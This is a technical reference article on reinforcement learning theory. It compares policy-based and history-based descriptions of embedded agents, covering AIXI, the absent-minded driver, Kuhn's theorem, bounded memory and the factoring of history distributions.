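# Policy-based and history-based models of embedded agents in reinforcement learning theory

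## Agents, environments and histories in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning studies algorithms that learn how to act by trial and error, with a numerical reward measuring how well they are doing. Its theory usually separates an agent, which acts, from an environment, which responds. One rule, called the policy, describes the agent, and a second rule describes the environment. The two interact only through the agent's actions and the signals the environment sends back. A theorist can instead describe agent and environment together, with a single probability distribution over everything the agent might do and receive.

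The choice of description matters a good deal for an embedded agent, though hardly at all for a chess program. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, and that world carries out its computations. Examples are a robot whose processor warms the room it is supposed to cool and a trading program in a market full of copies of itself. How much of the usual mathematics still applies to such agents depends on the exact assumptions behind separating agent from environment.

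### The interaction loop

The general setting comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's work on idealised agents, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes it carefully. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Leike assumes that the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. He gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

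The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. If the agent then takes action a and receives percept e, the new history is hae.

Two functions describe the interaction between agent and environment. The policy π gives the probability π(a|h) that the agent takes action a after history h. The environment ν gives the probability ν(e|h,a) of percept e after history h and action a. It takes the action as given and assigns it no probability. Determining the probability of a whole history therefore requires both a policy and an environment. Multiplying their probabilities step by step gives the history distribution, written ν^π.

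What the agent is after is value, the discounted reward it can expect from a given history onwards:

V(h) = (1−γ) · E( rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | h )

Here E is the expected value under ν^π, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The factor (1−γ) keeps the total between 0 and 1, and a reward of 1 at every step is worth exactly 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses this factor. If γ is 0.9, a single reward of 1 now is worth 0.1, and the first 29 steps carry just over 95% of the total weight.

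The action-value Q(h,a) is the value of taking action a now and following π from then on. Each of the two quantities determines the other, one step at a time:

V(h) = Σₐ π(a|h) Q(h,a)

Q(h,a) = Σₑ ν(e|h,a) ( (1−γ)r + γV(hae) )

where r is the reward contained in e. This pair of equations is the Bellman equation. A policy is optimal in ν if no other policy has a higher value after any history.

### Two meanings of "history-based"

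The words "policy-based" and "history-based" can mark two different contrasts, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Policies differ in what they take as input. A reactive policy picks its action from the current observation alone, which is enough for a thermostat. A history-based policy can use everything that has happened so far, as a blackjack player does when counting the cards already dealt. Most practical systems fall between the two, with a bounded memory that they update at each step.

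The other contrast is in what the theory takes as basic. It can start from a policy and an environment and derive the distribution over histories, or it can start from a distribution over histories and recover the agent and environment parts from it. Meulemans and colleagues do the latter. They call a single distribution λ over actions and percepts a "universe", and they treat the conditional probability λ(a|h) as the agent part and λ(e|h,a) as the environment part. They call agents of the usual kind "decoupled". Starting from histories also affects learning, because a learner with beliefs about whole universes can treat its own actions as evidence. For example, a program that finds itself cooperating in a game may raise its estimate of the probability that the other player, a copy of itself, is cooperating too.

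The two contrasts are independent. One can write down the history distribution of a thermostat, and one can give a policy the entire past while still modeling the environment separately. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains both senses. It uses "history-based" for the setting in which an agent exchanges actions and percepts with an environment, and also works with a "history distribution" over the results.

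### AIXI

The best-studied agent in this theory is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. Its policy depends on the whole history, and its theory treats the agent and environment as separate. AIXI specifies what an agent should do if all it knows about its environment is that some computer program could generate it.

The starting point is a prior that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Every environment ν in the class gets a weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to specify starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the intuition that any particular long explanation should get less weight because there are exponentially more long explanations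 than short ones.

AIXI predicts with the weighted average of all these environments, the mixture ξ:

ξ(e|h,a) = Σ w(ν|h) ν(e|h,a), summed over every ν in the class

Bayes' rule updates the weights after each percept, not after the agent's action alone, by multiplying the weight of ν by ν(e|h,a)/ξ(e|h,a). Suppose there are only two environments, with equal initial weights. In one, pressing a button always pays out, and in the other it pays out half the time. One payout moves the weights to 2/3 and 1/3, three payouts in a row move them to 8/9 and 1/9, and a single failure to pay out eliminates the first environment.

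What remains is planning. AIXI takes the action with the highest Q∗(h,a), where

Q∗(h,a) = Σₑ ξ(e|h,a) ( (1−γ)r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(hae,a′) )

The sum averages over the possible next percepts, and the maximum picks the best action in response to each. Written out in full, the formula alternates between maximums and sums until it reaches the planning horizon.

The order of these operations matters. Suppose an agent has two steps left, no discounting and three buttons. Either the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right one nothing, or the reverse, with equal odds. The middle button always gives 0.6. If the agent had to fix both presses in advance, its best plan would be to press the middle button twice, for a total of 1.2. An agent that can respond to what it sees should press left first. If it gets the reward, it presses left again for a total of 2; otherwise it switches to the right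 for a total of 1. The average is 1.5. Soares's informal summary describes AIXI as comparing fixed sequences of actions, which leaves out this ability to respond and therefore doesn't explain why AIXI sometimes accepts a lower expected immediate reward in order to explore.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of universal intelligence, namely expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. This is true by construction, but it is a weaker result than it sounds, because simplicity is measured by program length, which depends on the choice of reference computer. Leike shows that an unlucky choice can make AIXI perform badly. For any computable policy, there is what he calls a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the rewards it expects do not fall too close to zero. He concludes that the intelligence measure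 is subjective.

AIXI is also incomputable. Leike proves that no algorithm can approximate its choices even in the limit, although an algorithm can do this for agents whose value is within any fixed margin of AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) stress in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is therefore harder to compute than anything in its own class of hypotheses. This is awkward for embedded agents because AIXI can consider every computable world, but none of those worlds contains AIXI.

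### Probabilities that sum to less than one

A class that contains every program also contains programs that get stuck. An environment of this sort may produce a few percepts and then compute forever without another. For such cases the theory uses semimeasures, which relax the usual rules of probability. A semimeasure σ gives each finite sequence x a number σ(x), roughly the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty sequence gets at most 1, and for every x,

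σ(x) ≥ Σ σ(xy), summed over every possible next symbol y

Both conditions hold with equality for an ordinary probability measure. If a program produces percept 0 with probability 0.5, percept 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise hangs, its probabilities for the next percept sum to 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that the history stops there.

No general procedure can tell in advance which programs will hang, so AIXI does not exclude the faulty ones. It uses the class of lower semicomputable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approach from below with better and better lower bounds. Probabilities that sum to less than 1 can be rescaled afterwards, so that 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. This rescaling affects what an agent can learn once it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

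### Playing the game and living in it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what AIXI leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every possible game in his head and is uncertain only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, so she has no function to feed alternative actions into. The world is also bigger than she is, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it. Her mind is made of the same material as the rest of the world, so it can change or break.

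Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and offer AIXI as a good theory of them. An embedded agent, on their account, lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and consists of parts similar to the environment's. They sort the resulting problems into four areas:

- Decision theory asks what choosing the best action means without a function from actions to outcomes. How should an agent reason about taking action B if it can prove that it will take A? What if the world contains copies of it, or reliable predictions of it?
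- Embedded world-models are models small enough to fit inside the agent. The open problems include uncertainty about the results of calculations, models at several levels of detail, and goals whose terms turn out to match nothing in the real world.
- Robust delegation is the problem of an agent that builds, or turns into, a more intelligent successor. The first agent has to trust something smarter than itself, and the successor has to learn the original goals and accept correction.
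- Subsystem alignment concerns processes inside the agent that start to pursue ends of their own.

Demski and Garrabrant note that these areas overlap. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel is. The choice between policies and history distributions matters mainly for the first two areas.

However, Leike considers the dualistic picture accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games. Some of AIXI's alleged failures in the real world have also not been established. For example, people still argue over whether an AIXI robot would drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Wyeth and Hutter complain that the most obvious repair, using one universal distribution over both actions and percepts, was reputed to fail although nobody had proved it.

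Philosophers have two standard accounts of how someone in Emmy's position should evaluate an action. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both to agents that act repeatedly. Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome e by P(e|a), its probability given that the agent has taken action a. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, using P(e|do(a)) instead, where do(a) means setting the action from outside, so that it is evidence only about its own effects. The two theories agree for Alexei, because his button presses give him no information about the game beyond their effects on it.

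### The dualistic assumption in five parts

Statements of the dualistic assumption look similar but make different claims. For Leike, the agent is distinct from the environment and influences it only through actions, while the environment influences the agent only through percepts. Everitt and colleagues add that the environment has no other information about the agent. Soares pictures a wall with two slits, one for sensory data and one for motor signals. Wyeth and Hutter emphasise that nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy. A rival who has read the agent's source code violates the condition that Everitt and colleagues add, without necessarily overwriting anything.

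It helps to divide the assumption into the five parts below. This division is this reference's own and does not appear in this form in the works above. When all five parts hold, a policy-environment pair and a distribution over histories are interchangeable descriptions.

1. Actions leave the agent, and percepts reach it, through fixed channels.
2. Percepts depend on the actions the agent has taken, and never on the policy behind them.
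3. The action that the policy selects is the action that the world carries out.
4. Beliefs about the policy and beliefs about the environment are independent, so that evidence about one is no evidence about the other.
5. The agent's computation runs outside the environment, where it uses up nothing and leaves no trace.

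## Policies that see one observation and policies that see the whole history

If all five parts of the dualistic assumption hold, a policy describes everything an agent does. How well the agent can perform still depends on how much of the past its policy can use.

### When the current observation is enough

In a fully observed Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning, a reactive policy can do as well as one that uses the whole history. The probabilities of the next observation and reward in an MDP depend only on the current observation and the action, so ν(e|h,a) is the same for any two histories that end in the same observation. The Bellman equation then gives both histories the same optimal action values, so an action that is best after one is also best after the other. Chess is close to an MDP, because a player who takes over halfway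 through a game can find the best move from the board alone, apart from details such as whether the king has already moved.

Reactive policies can fail under partial observation, where different situations produce the same observation. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot whose user has just typed "yes". Without the earlier messages, the chatbot can't tell what the user has agreed to.

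An agent that knows the probabilities governing such an environment can replace the history with a belief, meaning a probability for each situation it might be in, and still act optimally. An agent without that knowledge can use the full history instead. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) notes that the full history always satisfies the Markov condition, since it leaves out nothing the agent has observed. But histories only get longer, so the agent never returns to one and can't learn what an action is worth by trying it many times after the same history.

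### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he must take the second exit off the highway (payoff 4). The first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0), and if he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look identical, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

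A deterministic reactive policy can't get him home, because that would take two different actions after the same observation. He can always exit and get 0, or always continue and get 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1−p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

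The expected payoff peaks at 4/3, when p = 2/3. The driver then gets home on only two nights in nine. A driver with a history-based policy gets 4 every time, because his history contains one "continue" at the second exit and none at the first.

Randomising helps here only because of a kind of forgetting that Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. A problem is absentminded if the decision maker can pass through the same information set (a group of situations it can't tell apart) twice in one run. They prove, following earlier work by Isbell, that without absentmindedness some deterministic strategy always does at least as well as any strategy that randomises at each decision. A reactive agent is absentminded whenever an observation recurs, so the best reactive policy in a partially observed environment may have to be random. An agent that remembers everything never needs to randomise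 against a fixed environment.

The driver's plan can also look wrong to him once he is on the road. Suppose he follows the best plan, p = 2/3. He reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he thinks the probability that it is the first is 0.6. If he reconsiders there, and assumes that his new p will apply at this exit and any later one, his best choice is p = 1/3. The only value he wouldn't want to revise in this way is p = 4/9, but its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is about 1.19, which is less than the original plan's.

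Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency. In their analysis, a driver at one exit controls only what he does there and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. With the other exit held at p = 2/3, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan.

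In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) questioned whether a driver must assume that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. The disagreement is about whether he is choosing an action or a policy. This distinction makes no difference for an agent with perfect recall, because a plan that is best at the start remains best at every point the agent reaches.

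### Kuhn's theorem

A player can randomise over a series of decisions in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player picks a complete deterministic plan at random before the start and then sticks to it. With a behavioural strategy, such as a policy π(a|h), the player randomises separately at each decision.

Voorneveld (2015) points out in the lecture slides *SF2972* that, for the absent-minded driver, choosing a plan at random beforehand and randomising at each exit cannot replace each other. If the driver tosses a coin in the bar to decide between "always exit" and "always continue", he never gets home. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time, which no choice of plan in the bar can achieve. Randomising at the exits also cannot reproduce the outcomes of the coin toss in the bar.

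Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this difference disappears under perfect recall, when players remember everything they knew and did at their earlier decisions. Every mixed strategy then has an equivalent behavioural strategy, which gives each outcome the same probability as the mixed strategy does. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, add that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks leave out. If every mixed strategy in a game has an equivalent behavioural strategy, the game must have perfect recall.

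The proof constructs an equivalent behavioural strategy from the player's probabilities over plans. At each decision, the player discards the plans that don't fit his earlier actions. He then rescales the probabilities of the remaining plans to sum to 1, and takes each action with the total probability of the plans that prescribe it. Suppose a player will press a left or right button twice, and has given probability 1/2 to the plan left-left, 1/4 to left-right and 1/4 to right-right. Under the behavioural strategy, he presses left first with probability 3/4. After a left press only the first two plans remain, so he presses left again with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. He therefore presses left twice with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the original probability of left-left.

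The recipe needs recall because it depends on the player's own past actions. For example, a man hides a key in one of two drawers and later forgets which. If he tosses one coin in advance to choose between the plans "hide left, look left" and "hide right, look right", and remembers the plan, he always finds the key. If he tosses separate coins for hiding and looking, he finds it half the time, and to do better while still hiding it at random, he would have to remember which drawer he used.

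A history-based policy has perfect recall because the history h contains every earlier action and percept. We can therefore use Kuhn's theorem to represent uncertainty about which policy an agent is running as a single policy, much as AIXI's mixture ξ represents uncertainty about the environment as a single environment.

### Memory as an update and an output

No physical agent can store an ever-growing history. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, therefore divide an agent's policy into two functions. A memory update computes the new agent state s′ from the old one, the last action and the observation that followed:

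s′ = u(s, a, o)

An output rule then picks an action, possibly at random, based only on the agent state. Every history-based policy has this form if the agent state can be the whole history, because u can add the latest action and observation to it. Abel and colleagues call an agent bounded if it has a fixed, finite set of states.

Two states are enough for the driver. He starts in "none passed", where he continues. The update then moves him to "one passed", where he exits. If his home were at the 17th exit, he would need 17 states.

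An agent with bounded memory must treat some different histories alike. With two actions and two observations, there are over a million possible histories of ten steps, while a ten-bit memory has only 1,024 states. This does little harm if the agent groups together histories that require the same action. But some policies need more than any finite memory. If a deterministic agent has n memory states and its observations never vary, it must repeat a state within n steps, and from then on it cycles forever. It can't follow the rule "try something new at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, ..." because the gaps between those steps eventually become longer than its cycle.

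Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and adjusts an entry after each step. The classic proof that it finds the right values in an MDP requires the adjustments to keep shrinking. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear how to arrange this with finitely many agent states, and they leave open whether a bounded version with the same guarantee exists.

An agent can also store memories outside itself, so what it can remember depends on what it can write to as well as on its own storage. Harutyunyan and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries. An agent with a reactive policy can do the same if it can write notes and read them back, because the notes become part of its current observation. Piccione and Rubinstein have to forbid the driver such devices, because otherwise he could put a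 coin on the dashboard when he passes the first exit.

### Learning what to remember

The designer of an agent with limited memory has to decide what the agent should store. Kar and colleagues describe two earlier approaches. One fixes the memory update and learns only the output rule. The other trains the memory to predict future observations, which can waste space on details that don't affect reward. Their own method learns the update and the output rule together, with reward as the only goal.

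They let the memory update be random, so that u(s′|s,a,o) is a probability and small changes to it have smooth effects. Let J be the expected total reward of an episode, and let Rₜ be the reward from step t until the end. Kar and colleagues prove that the gradient of J, the direction in which to change the agent's parameters to increase reward fastest, is

∇J = E[ Σₜ Rₜ ( ∇log u(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁,oₜ) + ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

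Here the agent receives observation oₜ just before it chooses action aₜ. The formula treats storing something in memory as a kind of action. If the driver happens to note that he has passed an exit, and then gets home, the algorithm makes him more likely to do so again. The agent can estimate the gradient from complete episodes without a model of the environment.

Kar and colleagues also prove that the gradient shrinks towards zero as training continues if the step sizes decrease suitably. On five tasks that require memory, they report better results than two methods that learn by prediction and have memories of comparable size.

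The gradient can be zero even when the agent has not found the best policy. This happens if the driver's memory contains only random noise and he continues with probability 2/3 whatever is in it. Improving the memory alone has no effect because his output rule ignores it, and changing the output rule alone can't help because the memory contains no useful information. His payoff is 4/3, although he could get 4 by using two memory states well. Random errors in the gradient estimates may move him off this point, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee that they will.

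### A learning algorithm as one fixed function

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define an agent as any function from histories to probabilities over actions. Such a function is a history-based policy, and they see no real distinction between an agent and a policy.

An agent that learns can still follow one fixed function of history. For example, a program with two buttons might start by estimating the value of each at 0.5. After each press, it moves the estimate for that button halfway towards the reward it received. It always presses the button with the higher estimate, and chooses left if they are equal, so its first press is left. If the reward is 0, the estimate for left falls to 0.25 and the program switches to right. An observer would say that the program has learned, but the rule that takes it from "left, 0" to "right" was fixed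 before the first press. The estimates are part of the agent state, and learning is part of the memory update. Q-learning is a fixed function of history in the same sense, provided that the function includes the rules for setting step sizes and starting values.

If every agent is a fixed function, we need another way to say which agents learn. Abel and colleagues start with a set of simpler agents, called a basis, such as all the policies that one neural network can represent with different weights. A learning rule selects a member of the basis after each history. They prove that any agent in any environment behaves as if it were switching between members of a basis that doesn't include the agent itself, and that infinitely many such bases exist. They call an agent a continual learning agent, relative to a given basis, if it never settles on one member for good. A continual reinforcement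 learning problem is one in which all of the best available agents are continual learning agents.

In Abel and colleagues' main example, the environment switches at random between different MDPs, with a probability of 0.001 at each step, and the agent can't see which one is active. Any fixed member of their basis soon becomes the wrong one. In an experiment with ten MDPs, Q-learning with a constant step size, which keeps learning, earned more reward on average over 250 runs than a version whose step size shrank towards zero. They call this result unsurprising. The benefit of their framework is that it can define "never stops learning" without mentioning neural networks, tables or any other mechanism.

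A drawback of this definition is that whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. A program that presses left, right, left, right forever and ignores everything it observes is a continual learner relative to the basis "always left" and "always right", because it never settles on either. If the alternating program itself is added to the basis, it is no longer a continual learner. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence but reply that in practice the basis isn't arbitrary, because designers choose an architecture and have limited computing power. This is a fair answer for a neural network whose weights an algorithm adjusts. It is less helpful for an agent found already running, where nobody has specified which part is the basis and which part is the learning rule.

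### What it means for a bounded agent to settle down

In an MDP, an agent has converged when its action probabilities for each observation stop changing. In a general environment, the agent may never face the same situation twice, so this can't always be checked. Abel and colleagues' work on bounded agents instead gives two definitions of convergence based on the agent's own states.

At any time, there is a smallest number of states that an agent would need to behave as it will from then on, whatever happens next. This number can fall as the agent finishes learning, but it never rises, so it must eventually stop changing. The final number is called the agent's limiting size. In a bandit problem, where there is only one situation and several actions, an agent that ends up using the same action probabilities forever has a limiting size of 1. In an MDP, an agent that settles on a reactive policy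 has a limiting size no larger than the number of possible observations.

The other definition concerns performance. An agent's distortion is the largest difference in expected future performance between two occasions on which it is in the same agent state. The absent-minded driver, for example, is in the same state at both exits, but with p = 2/3 his expected payoff is 4/3 at the first and 2 at the second, a difference of 2/3. Distortion also never rises as earlier occasions are excluded, and Abel and colleagues use its limit to define convergence.

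In an MDP, any bounded agent whose state always includes the latest observation has zero distortion. Abel and colleagues also construct a Q-learning agent, with more limited capacity, whose distortion stays above zero even in an MDP. They show that behaviour can converge before or after performance, so a single notion of convergence would not capture both. For example, an agent's behaviour may have stopped getting simpler while the performance it can expect from the same internal state is still changing.

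### Replacing the Markov decision process

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue against starting from the MDP because it encourages researchers to look for one optimal policy and stop training once they find it. This makes little sense for an agent that should keep learning. The usual theory also tends to assume that an agent can return to earlier situations or that someone can reset the world. They propose starting from a history process instead of an MDP. A history process is the general environment ν(e|h,a), with no guarantee that anything repeats.

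Without such a promise, an agent may have no way to learn how good the best policy would have been. Bowling and Elelimy therefore propose judging an agent by its hindsight rationality. After each history, the rest of the environment is in effect a new world for the agent. The agent's regret for a systematic change to its policies, such as using one fixed policy throughout, is how much more expected reward the change would have given it in each world, averaged over all the worlds it has passed through. An agent is hindsight rational for a given set of changes if its regret for each of them goes to zero.

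Bowling and Elelimy consider the objection that nobody can observe how much reward an alternative policy would have received. They answer that an agent that acts randomly enough can estimate it by giving more weight to the experiences the alternative would have made more likely. A harder problem is that the alternative would also have led the agent into different worlds. They deliberately ignore this and evaluate the alternative only in the worlds the agent actually reached. They concede that regret therefore can't rank agents that end up in different worlds.

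Hindsight rationality has a serious limitation. It can show that an agent is adapting well to its current situation, but it is little help in judging whether the agent should have entered it. If an agent locks itself in an empty room on its first day, and no action there ever earns reward, then no alternative would do better from then on and its average regret goes to zero. Hindsight rationality therefore works better as an additional test than as a replacement for expected reward.

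### Change inside the agent

A broader objection to modelling agents as policies is that it puts all the change in the environment. But people form habits and revise their values, and machines wear out. Someone who assumes that a fixed rule produces another person's behaviour may conclude that the person can't change, or attribute every change to the outside world. Letting every part of the policy vary isn't an easy fix, because much of the theory consists of comparisons between fixed policies.

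The objection is right about reactive policies, which give the same action probabilities every time an observation recurs. It is much weaker against Abel and colleagues' definition, which lets action probabilities depend on the whole history. A person who has put off a task ten times may be more likely to put it off again, but their history differs from that of someone facing the task for the first time, so one fixed function of history can describe both the habit and how it formed.

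History-based policies can describe changing goals, but detecting those changes remains a practical problem. Because no history ever recurs, infinitely many functions fit the record of a single life. Inferring what a person wants from what they do therefore requires assuming that something stays the same, and methods for doing this often assume it is the person's goals.

An agent's behaviour can also change in ways that its experience does not explain. A stray particle may flip a bit in a robot's processor, so that two robots with identical histories act differently. If the chance of this depends only on the history, the flip amounts to a random choice between two policies, and by Kuhn's theorem a single history-based policy can give the same probabilities. However, that policy describes what the robot does rather than what its program selects, and this difference matters when the world can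 overwrite the policy. The method also fails if whatever flipped the bit affects later percepts other than through the robot's actions, because the robot's odd behaviour is then evidence about its environment, and one can't describe the two separately.

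## How the separation of agent and environment links policies to history distributions

If an agent and its environment are described separately, we can find the probability of any history by multiplying the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Recovering the agent and environment from a distribution over histories requires dividing by the probabilities of histories, which is impossible when a history has probability zero. Histories that contain an action the agent never takes have probability zero, but the agent needs to know what would happen in them to compare its options.

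### Multiplying a policy by an environment

Written out in full, the history distribution is a product over all steps:

ν^π(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = Πᵢ π(aᵢ|hᵢ) ν(eᵢ|hᵢ,aᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the history before step i, and Πᵢ multiplies the terms for steps 1 to t. Suppose a slot machine has two buttons, and the left one pays out with probability 0.7. An agent starts by pressing the left button with probability 0.5, and after a payout it presses the same button again with probability 0.9. The history "left, payout, left, no payout" then has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0945.

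Grouping the same numbers by source gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the policy and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the environment. Wyeth and Hutter write the environment's share as ν(e₁…eₜ‖a₁…aₜ), where the double bar separates the percepts from the actions, which are treated as given. For any fixed sequence of actions, this share adds up to 1 over all possible sequences of percepts. With two buttons and two presses, there are four possible sequences of actions, so the share adds up to 4 over all histories and is therefore not a probability distribution over them.

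The grouping is useful for comparing policies. If two policies face the same environment, the environment's factor in a history's probability is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio. A second agent that chooses between the buttons at random every time contributes a factor of 0.25 to the probability of the history above, so the first agent is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 times as likely to produce it. This calculation doesn't require knowing how often the left button gives a reward.

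An agent can therefore reweight its own experience to estimate how well another policy would have done. Bowling and Elelimy's estimates of regret rely on this. Learning about one policy while following another is called off-policy learning. Leike notes that it is harder in practice but tends to need less data, because the agent can keep using what it recorded under its old policies. The cancellation depends on part 2 of the dualistic assumption, so the environment's share no longer cancels if the machine pays out differently to different policies.

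### Dividing a history distribution

Now start from a history distribution λ. The probability of an action given the past, and of a percept given the past and the action, are ratios:

λ(a|h) = λ(ha)/λ(h)

λ(e|h,a) = λ(hae)/λ(ha)

Multiplying these ratios along a history cancels everything except λ of the whole history. Every history distribution is therefore the product of some policy and some environment.

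λ may not determine a unique policy and environment. If an agent always presses left, λ gives probability zero to every history that contains a right press, and the second ratio becomes zero divided by zero. The right button could pay out every time in one environment and break the machine in another. Both environments would give this agent the same history distribution and the same expected reward, even though the best policy in the first would break the machine in the second. Under a deterministic policy, most histories have probability zero. With two actions and two percepts, there are 1,024 possible histories of five steps, and a deterministic policy can reach at most 32 of them.

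The history distribution can leave the policy underdetermined too. A smoke alarm in a building that never has smoke produces the same history whether it works or not. The history distribution covers everything that will happen, but a working alarm and a broken one have different policies because they would respond differently to smoke.

A policy-environment pair thus contains more information than the history distribution it produces, and the agent needs some of that extra information to choose an action. To compare the action values Q(h,a), it needs a value for every action, including those it is certain not to take. This is one form of Demski and Garrabrant's question about how an agent should reason about taking action B if it can prove that it will take action A.

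Randomising the policy removes the gap in the environment. If the policy gives every action a positive probability after every history, conditioning recovers the environment at every history the environment allows. Any positive probability is enough mathematically, but if an action has probability one in a million, a learner estimating the ratios from experience will need about a million visits to a situation, on average, to see that action there once.

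### Wyeth and Hutter's two maps

Wyeth and Hutter give the two directions names. The map "dual" combines an environment and a policy into a history distribution, so dual(ν,π) is another name for ν^π. The map "env" takes a history distribution, keeps its conditional probabilities for percepts, and discards those for actions:

env(λ)(e₁…eₜ‖a₁…aₜ) = Πᵢ λ(eᵢ|hᵢ,aᵢ)

They require λ to be positive on every history, which avoids the division by zero.

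Applying dual and then env returns the original environment if the policy takes every action with positive probability. Applying env to λ first discards the policy, so recovering λ requires pairing the environment with λ's own action probabilities. Any environment can be stored as a history distribution by filling in the missing action probabilities, and Wyeth and Hutter suggest making all actions equally likely. For example, if each percept copies the action, 0 or 1, then after ten steps each of the 1,024 histories in which every percept matches its action has probability 1/1,024, and all others have probability zero. The conditional probabilities for percepts give back the copying rule.

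This works for probabilities in general, but Wyeth and Hutter warn that it does not seem to work within the lower semicomputable functions, the class on which AIXI is built. A program can approximate these functions from below, but it need not give a bound on the error. An example is the probability that a program fed random bits eventually prints a 1. Running the program on more inputs and for longer can only reveal more cases in which it does.

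Multiplication preserves lower semicomputability. If the estimates for π and ν both rise towards their true values, so does their product, so dual turns a lower semicomputable pair into a lower semicomputable history distribution. Division can fail to preserve it, because the ratio falls when the denominator's estimate rises faster than the numerator's. Suppose the current estimates are 0.2 for λ(hae) and 0.4 for λ(ha), which gives 0.5 for the conditional probability. If the estimate for λ(ha) later rises to 0.8 while the other stays at 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.25, so 0.5 could not be relied on as a lower bound.

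Wyeth and Hutter state that some conditional probabilities of a lower semicomputable distribution are not lower semicomputable. They are more cautious about env, which is a product of many such probabilities, and say that a clean counterexample is harder to find. This problem does not arise for a history distribution that is positive everywhere and computable to any desired accuracy, because its conditional probabilities are then computable too. The problem matters for universal agents because a universal mixture over history distributions need not contain the same environments as AIXI's mixture.

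### Testing whether percepts depend on the policy

Because any single history distribution factors into a policy and an environment, it can never show that part 2 of the dualistic assumption is false. Part 2 is a claim about what would happen under other policies. Testing it requires a rule that assigns a history distribution λ_π to each policy π in some set. Say that π reaches a history if λ_π gives that history positive probability. One ordinary environment accounts for the whole rule exactly when two conditions hold:

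1. After every history h that π reaches, λ_π(a|h) = π(a|h).
2. The probability λ_π(e|h,a) is the same for every policy π that reaches h and then takes action a with positive probability.

One direction of the proof assumes that a single environment ν produces all the distributions. On histories that π can reach, the conditional probabilities under ν^π are then π(a|h) for actions and ν(e|h,a) for percepts, and the percept probabilities don't depend on the policy.

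For the other direction, suppose that both conditions hold. Define ν(e|h,a) as the value on which all policies that reach h and a agree, and choose any probabilities where no policy reaches h and a. The probability under λ_π of a history that π reaches is the product of the conditional probabilities along it. By the two conditions, these equal the corresponding probabilities under π and ν, so the product is the history's probability under ν^π.

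If π does not reach the history, the history's probability first drops to zero at some action or percept. If it is an action, π assigns it probability zero by condition 1; if it is a percept, ν assigns it probability zero by definition. In both cases ν^π also assigns the history probability zero, so the two distributions agree everywhere.

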